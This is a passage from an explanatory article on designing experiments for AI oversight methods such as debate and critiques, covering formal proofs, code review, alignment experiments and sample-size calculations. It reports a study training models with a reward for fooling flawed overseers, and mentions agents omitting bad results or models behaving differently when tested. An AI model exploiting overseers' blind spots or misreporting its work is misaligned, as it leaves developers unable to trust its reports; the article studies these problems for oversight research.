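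The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and doesn't measure how often experts reach this kind of impasse. But it identifies a real weakness in the theory of debate, because a proof that the judge needs to answer only one question is of limited use if people can't answer that question reliably.

### Proofs, code and experiments

Three jobs that AI systems already do, or may soon do, show how much the answer depends on the work.

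| Job | Main gap | What helps most | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | Time | A program that checks every step | Deciding whether the formal statement means what it should |
| Reviewing a large code change | Time | A critic that points to a specific fault, and good tests | Faults that neither the author nor the critic can locate |
| Judging an alignment experiment | Reasoning | Criticism of the design, and complete logs | Deciding what the result implies about real behaviour |

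A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. It states all its premises and breaks the argument into tiny steps, so the only obstacle for a careful person checking it would be its enormous length, which a computer can handle. OpenAI released Lean proofs of all ten of its August results, and Quartz reports that none contains a "sorry", the word that marks a step left unproved. Readers can therefore know that the formal conclusions follow without working through 249 pages of mathematics.

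A person still has to read each formal statement and decide whether it expresses the problem mathematicians care about. If a definition leaves out the hard cases, a flawless proof may establish something trivial. According to the announcement thezvi quotes, the model translated its own arguments into Lean, which is a good reason for someone else to check the translation. Checking it takes expertise, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

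Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to oversee. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't easily establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review. Experts also miss errors. The first version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected it. A proof checker would presumably have rejected the faulty version. The team behind the 2023 protocol had formalised one of its main theorems in Lean.

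Code review has no such complete check, because people rarely write down everything a program should do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a debate over a large code change might go. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes a step that calls a library (a package of code somebody else wrote). The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can then look up which version is installed without reading the rest of the change.

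The main saving in this example is time, because a programmer with enough hours could probably have found most ordinary bugs herself. The debate does end, though, on a missing fact that isn't in the code. The example is also imagined, and the experimental results are less clear-cut. When Elasky and colleagues gave judges a critic for programming problems, only one of three pairs of models clearly benefited.

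A well-hidden fault may be different, because it can work like an obfuscated argument. The reviewing system finds signs that something is wrong but can't locate the fault, and more time may not help. In prover-estimator debate, Bob would give the author's claims low probabilities until the author supplied enough tests to make the case convincing as a whole. The author then does more of the work, but a reviewer must still judge whether the tests cover the cases that matter.

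An alignment experiment tests whether an AI system will behave as people intend. Suppose an AI agent reports that its successor gave honest answers in 200 test conversations. The reviewer has the code, the full log and a month to check the report, and she can repeat the test herself. She still has to decide whether honesty in a test is good evidence that the successor will be honest when lying would benefit it and nobody is watching.

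Some mistakes in such work are easy to see once someone points them out. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the tested model that it is being tested. A human reviewer might not look for this mistake because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it. A critic could correct such an oversight in one sentence but couldn't settle how much the 200 conversations prove, because informed people may disagree about that even after hearing every argument.

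Reasoning is therefore the main gap in this job, as long as the agent reports everything it did. Neither the agent nor the reviewer can look up the successor's aims, so any advantage the agent has must come from weighing the evidence better. If the agent has left out the conversations that went badly, the missing facts matter more, because a better reasoner with the same report would be just as mistaken. Errors also do more harm here than in most research. Other scientists can usually correct a wrong result later, but developers who trust a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

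No single ranking of the gaps fits all three jobs, because the order depends on whether people can judge the parts of the work and whether a trustworthy record contains the facts. Both conditions hold for formal proofs, but often neither holds for safety judgements. The order can also change within one job, since a complete log gives reviewers more to read and a proof checker leaves them only the definitions to check. A developer who generalised from mathematics would invest in proof checkers and reviewers' hours, but neither would help much in deciding whether a safety test is meaningful.

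## Designing an experiment around one gap

The main gap differs from job to job, so an oversight experiment should start from a job that someone will have to do. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Name the real oversight job and the point in it where the overseer is likely to fail.
2. State which gap would cause that failure.
3. Choose a stand-in with the same gap.
4. Show that the stand-in has this gap and that its other gaps are small.
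5. Measure three scores on the same questions: direct answering, a judge who lacks nothing, and the protocol under test.
6. Run a restoration test, giving back one missing thing at a time, to see how much of the protocol's benefit remains.
7. Limit the claim to the gap tested.

### From the job to the stand-in

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) has an example that suits the first two steps. An AI system drafts a bill, and an overseer has to read it, predict its effects as law, and decide whether they serve the bill's stated goals. She may skim a long bill and miss a loophole, which is a time gap. She may know too little about the world to predict the effects, which is a knowledge gap. Or she may have all the facts and still fail to work out the consequences, which is a reasoning gap. She may also favour a clause because she is attached to it, a bias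 that none of the three gaps covers. An experiment on "overseeing legislation" would mix all of these problems. To test only reasoning, an experiment could give people all the facts and plenty of time, then ask them to work out the bill's consequences.

The third step is to find a stand-in with the right weakness.

| Stand-in | Knowledge gap | Reasoning gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge denied the source text | Reproduced: the answer is in a text the judge hasn't read | Not: the judge reasons as well as before | Not: the judge can read the whole exchange |
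| Smaller or older model | Partly: it knows fewer facts, but shares many with the larger model | Partly: it makes more errors of inference, but usually lacks facts too | Not: it reads quickly and never tires |
| Capable model told to act ignorant | Partly: some models ignore a fact on request, but many still use it | Not: small models told to act as young children still solved hard exam questions | Unknown: the studies assigned ages, beliefs or missing facts, not deadlines |
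| Capable model with little room to think | Not: it keeps every fact it learned | Not: it keeps its trained skill | Partly: it has few steps to reason in, but still processes every word |
| Person without expertise | Reproduced: she has never learned the field's facts | Partly: she lacks practice in the field's inferences, but few experiments separate this from missing facts | Not: she can take as long as she likes unless the experimenter sets a deadline |
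| Competent person with a deadline | Not: the facts are in front of her | Not: she could follow the argument given longer | Reproduced: more time would raise her score |

"Reproduced" means only that the stand-in has the weakness. The weakness may be much larger in a person who oversees a superhuman system.

None of these stand-ins has only a reasoning gap. An experimenter can come closest by giving a novice or a smaller model every fact an expert would use and as much time as needed.

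### Checking that the gap is there

A model's place in public rankings doesn't show whether it can already answer a particular set of questions. Carro and colleagues chose model judges that ranked below their debater on standard benchmarks, but those models could already answer most of the study's questions, which only a test on those questions could have shown.

Confirming that the intended gap is present takes few judgements, because the effect should be large. If the missing document raises accuracy from 55% to 85%, about 33 judgements with the document and 33 without it give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Showing that the other gaps are small takes far more judgements. If an experimenter gives some judges extra time and measures no gain with 200 judgements in each group, the true gain could still be nearly 10 points. With 750 in each group, it could still be about 5. Finding "no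 significant effect" in a small pilot is therefore weak evidence that a gap is absent.

In step five, the judge without the gap shows the most the protocol could add. For a knowledge gap, this judge has the source, and for a time gap, the judge has no deadline. For a reasoning gap, the judge could be an expert, or a novice with a worked explanation.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that when a text is hidden, a judge who answers alone has less information than one who reads a debate. Debate could therefore outperform the direct-answering baseline just by passing on facts. An experimenter can control for this by adding a group of judges who see the debaters' quotations but not their arguments.

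Using consultancy as the baseline can make a protocol look too good for a different reason. In their maths experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used the agent score difference, which measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Letting the judge question a consultant scored much worse on this measure than giving the judge no help, while showing the judge a single argument scored about the same as no help (1.23 against 1.24). Debate scored much higher than consultancy but only slightly higher than no help.

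For step six, it helps to keep the arguments fixed and change only the judge. Elasky and colleagues did this with 976 programming problems, keeping every transcript but replacing the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the larger model that had played the debaters. Under consultancy, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 69.2 to 80.5. With a critic, it rose only from 83.3 to 83.7, so the critic's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Evidently, a more capable judge could work out for itself most of what the critic had added.

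They also gave the smaller judge simpler instructions. The original prompt had told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to build its own check of the program. Removing those instructions raised its score under consultancy by 8 points, to 77.4, compared with a gain of 11 points from using a larger judge. An experimenter should find out whether a different prompt would raise a judge's score before blaming that score on weak reasoning.

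### Overseers with programmed flaws

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* also describes an experiment in which the researchers wrote each overseer's flaws themselves, so they knew exactly what the flaws were. They used a simplified version of the word game Codenames, with six good words and four bad ones. A language model gives a clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of how close they are in meaning to the clue, stopping when it hits a bad word. The clue's true score is the number of good words guessed before that. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to give clues that an overseer would score highly.

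The overseer is another program, which estimates a clue's score by repeatedly asking which of two words is closer to the clue. The researchers wrote a flawless version and three flawed ones:

- The lazy overseer ignores two of the good words, so it scores some clues too low.
- The negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, so it scores some clues too high.
- The biased overseer looks at every word but underrates how close two of the bad words are, so it also scores some clues too high.

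They compared three ways of training. In the simplest one, the overseer scores the clue without help. In consultancy, the model lists the good words it is aiming at, which makes up for laziness because the overseer doesn't have to search for them. In the critiques method, a second model also names bad words that it claims the guesser would pick before one of the listed words, and the overseer checks only those claims. This makes up for both laziness and negligence. Neither consultancy nor critiques helps the biased overseer, because its comparisons are wrong.

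The researchers also trained models with an extra reward for fooling the overseer. A clue earned this reward when the flawed overseer rated it higher than a flawless one would. The table gives the average true score over 4,096 games, first without this reward and then with it.

| Overseer | Scores alone | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29, 3.29 | 3.11, 3.11 | 2.95, 2.87 |
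| Lazy | 3.06, 2.71 | 3.11, 3.11 | 2.95, 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78, 1.73 | 2.70, 2.35 | 2.95, 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69, 1.46 | 2.76, 2.38 | 2.60, 2.40 |

Some rows match because a method that covers a flaw makes the flawed overseer behave just like the flawless one.

The extra reward made the uncovered flaws much easier to see. Without it, consultancy and critiques had fairly similar scores with the negligent overseer (2.70 and 2.95), although only critiques covers negligence. Adding the reward widened the gap (2.35 and 2.87). When the negligent overseer worked alone, the reward lowered the true score from 2.78 to 1.73 but the overseer's own estimate only from 4.22 to 4.00, so a developer who saw only the estimate would have missed most of the drop.

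Critiques protected the model from a negligent overseer, but with them its scores stayed below the 3.29 it reached when a flawless overseer worked alone, and training took more computing. Each entry comes from a single training run, so small differences between entries may be due to chance.

The lazy and negligent overseers have something close to a time gap, because they could make every comparison correctly but skip some. The biased overseer makes the comparisons but gets some wrong, and more time wouldn't help it. None of the overseers lacks a document or has to follow a long argument, so the experiment mostly tests attention.

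A toy overseer also leaves out much of what makes people hard to study. A tired reviewer may be lazy, negligent and biased at once, and may accept a criticism because it sounds confident. The program checks every criticism it receives, however confident it sounds, whereas one of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested mostly stopped checking when it had a critic. The researchers acknowledge that their code alone determines which method covers which flaw. The training runs add a measure of how far a model exploits a flaw that remains.

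The post's advice for step seven is stricter than common practice. Researchers who claim that a result will carry over should explain how the method makes up for the overseer's weakness, then argue that it would work the same way in the real job. In debates about a hidden story, the method might work because debaters find the decisive quotation. Finding it could also help in a contract dispute involving a large archive, but it is a poor reason to trust debate about an alignment experiment, where the reviewer may already have the full log.

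### Comparing two gaps in the review of research claims

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether debate helps reviewers of research claims more when they lack a fact or when they can't draw an inference. The reviewers are people without statistical training, and each has to decide whether a study supports its conclusion.

One study, written in a flawed and a sound version, reports that people who finished a course of sleeping pills slept an hour longer than people who finished a course of placebos. Its appendix gives each group's dropout rate. In the flawed version, 40% of the sleeping-pill group dropped out, compared with 5% of the placebo group. In the sound version, 5% of each group dropped out. A reviewer needs the figures from the appendix to judge the claim. She also has to realize that if the people who slept badly are the ones who quit, the rest will look better even if the pill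 does nothing.

The experimenter can create either gap with the same studies and the same kind of reviewer. For a knowledge gap, reviewers get a short lesson on how dropouts distort results, but no appendix. For a reasoning gap, they get the appendix but no lesson. Half of each group answers directly, and the other half first reads a debate between two models that have all the material. Nobody has a deadline, and each person judges one study. A few more reviewers get both the lesson and the appendix, to show how well a fully informed judge does.

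The experimenter should choose studies on which direct answering gives about the same accuracy under both gaps, say 55%. Suppose debate then raises accuracy to 70% for reviewers who lack the fact and to 60% for those who lack the inference. The gains are 15 and 5 points, a difference of 10 points.

To detect that difference, the experiment needs enough judgements to make the difference 2.80 standard errors in size. A test at the 5% level needs an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and to get one 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. The number of judgements needed is proportional to the square of 2.80, which is 7.84, and to the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgement, which is about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 when accuracy is near 60%.

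A gain compares two cells, so it includes the chance variation of both. To detect a gain of 10 points, each cell needs

n = 7.84 × (2 × 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 376 judgements.

The difference between two gains includes the variation of all four cells:

n = 7.84 × (4 × 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 753 judgements.

Measuring one gain takes about 375 judgements in each of two cells, or 750 in total. Measuring the difference between two gains takes about 750 judgements in each of four cells, or 3,000 in total. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 judgements would take 1,000 person-hours.

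Testing each gain separately doesn't show whether the gains differ, though it saves money. With 375 judgements per cell, a gain of 12 points would be statistically significant and a gain of 6 would not, yet the 6-point difference between them could easily be chance. An experimenter who reported that debate "works for missing facts but not for weak reasoning" would be claiming more than the data show.

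Standard labels for effect sizes can also mislead. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, 20 in each of ten groups, to detect a "medium" interaction between the protocol and people's prior beliefs. In the four-cell design above, an interaction of that size would mean the two gains differ by about 49 percentage points. Experimenters should convert these labels into percentage points before deciding how many people to recruit.

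The calculation assumes that every judgement is independent. If each reviewer judges ten studies, her verdicts will tend to resemble one another, perhaps because she is unusually careful or trusting. With a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts from the same person, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, from 750 per cell to about 1,090. Reusing a study has a similar effect that can be larger. If 25 people in each cell judge each study and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4.

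Using the same studies in all four cells recovers some precision, because an unusually hard study lowers every score and part of its effect cancels out when the cells are compared. Elasky and colleagues similarly compared protocols problem by problem, and they estimate that they could have detected a gain of about 3 to 5 points for the two pairs of models that didn't benefit from a critic. The experimenter still needs many different studies, because 3,000 verdicts on only five would provide little evidence about others.

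A clear result, such as debate helping more with missing facts, would apply only to short studies, these debaters, and inferences that a one-page lesson can teach. The result might differ for derivations that take years of training to follow.

### Signs that the experiment has failed

Four problems can spoil such an experiment, and the experimenter can look for all of them before running the main comparison.

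**The judge already knows the answer.** In this case, the judge scores well above guessing when answering directly, or barely improves when given the missing document. The experimenter can switch to newer or invented material, or drop the questions that judges get right unaided. Dropping questions after a single attempt also removes those the judge got right by luck, so she should measure the starting score again on the remaining questions.

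**The judge is too weak to use the arguments.** One sign is that its accuracy rises when it gets the source but not when it reads a debate, as happened with Gemma 7B. Another is that its verdict changes when the two sides swap places. For experiments with a critic, Elasky and colleagues recommend first confirming that the critic is more accurate than the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. If the critic is no better than the judge, a null result may not be due to the judge's weakness.

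**The judge abstains.** Many answers are missing, and the scoring program may count them as errors. Suppose a judge answers 60 of 100 two-choice questions, gets 45 right and declines the other 40. Its accuracy is 45% if abstentions count as wrong, 75% on the questions it answered, and about 65% if it had guessed the rest. The experimenter should require an answer or report abstentions separately. Small changes in prompt wording can also change accuracy a great deal. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, adding a description of the school curriculum to the "idk" prompt raised accuracy on questions above the role's level from 37.2% to 55.5% for Gemma, and from 43.4% to 69.6% for Qwen.

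**The groups start at different levels.** In Carro and colleagues' study, the debate group started about 10 points below the consultancy group. A group that starts low by chance will tend to rise on a second attempt, even if the protocol does nothing. The experimenter can reduce this problem by testing people first, then randomly dividing those with similar scores between the groups. If a difference remains, she should compare final scores among people who started at the same level, using an analysis she chose before seeing the results.
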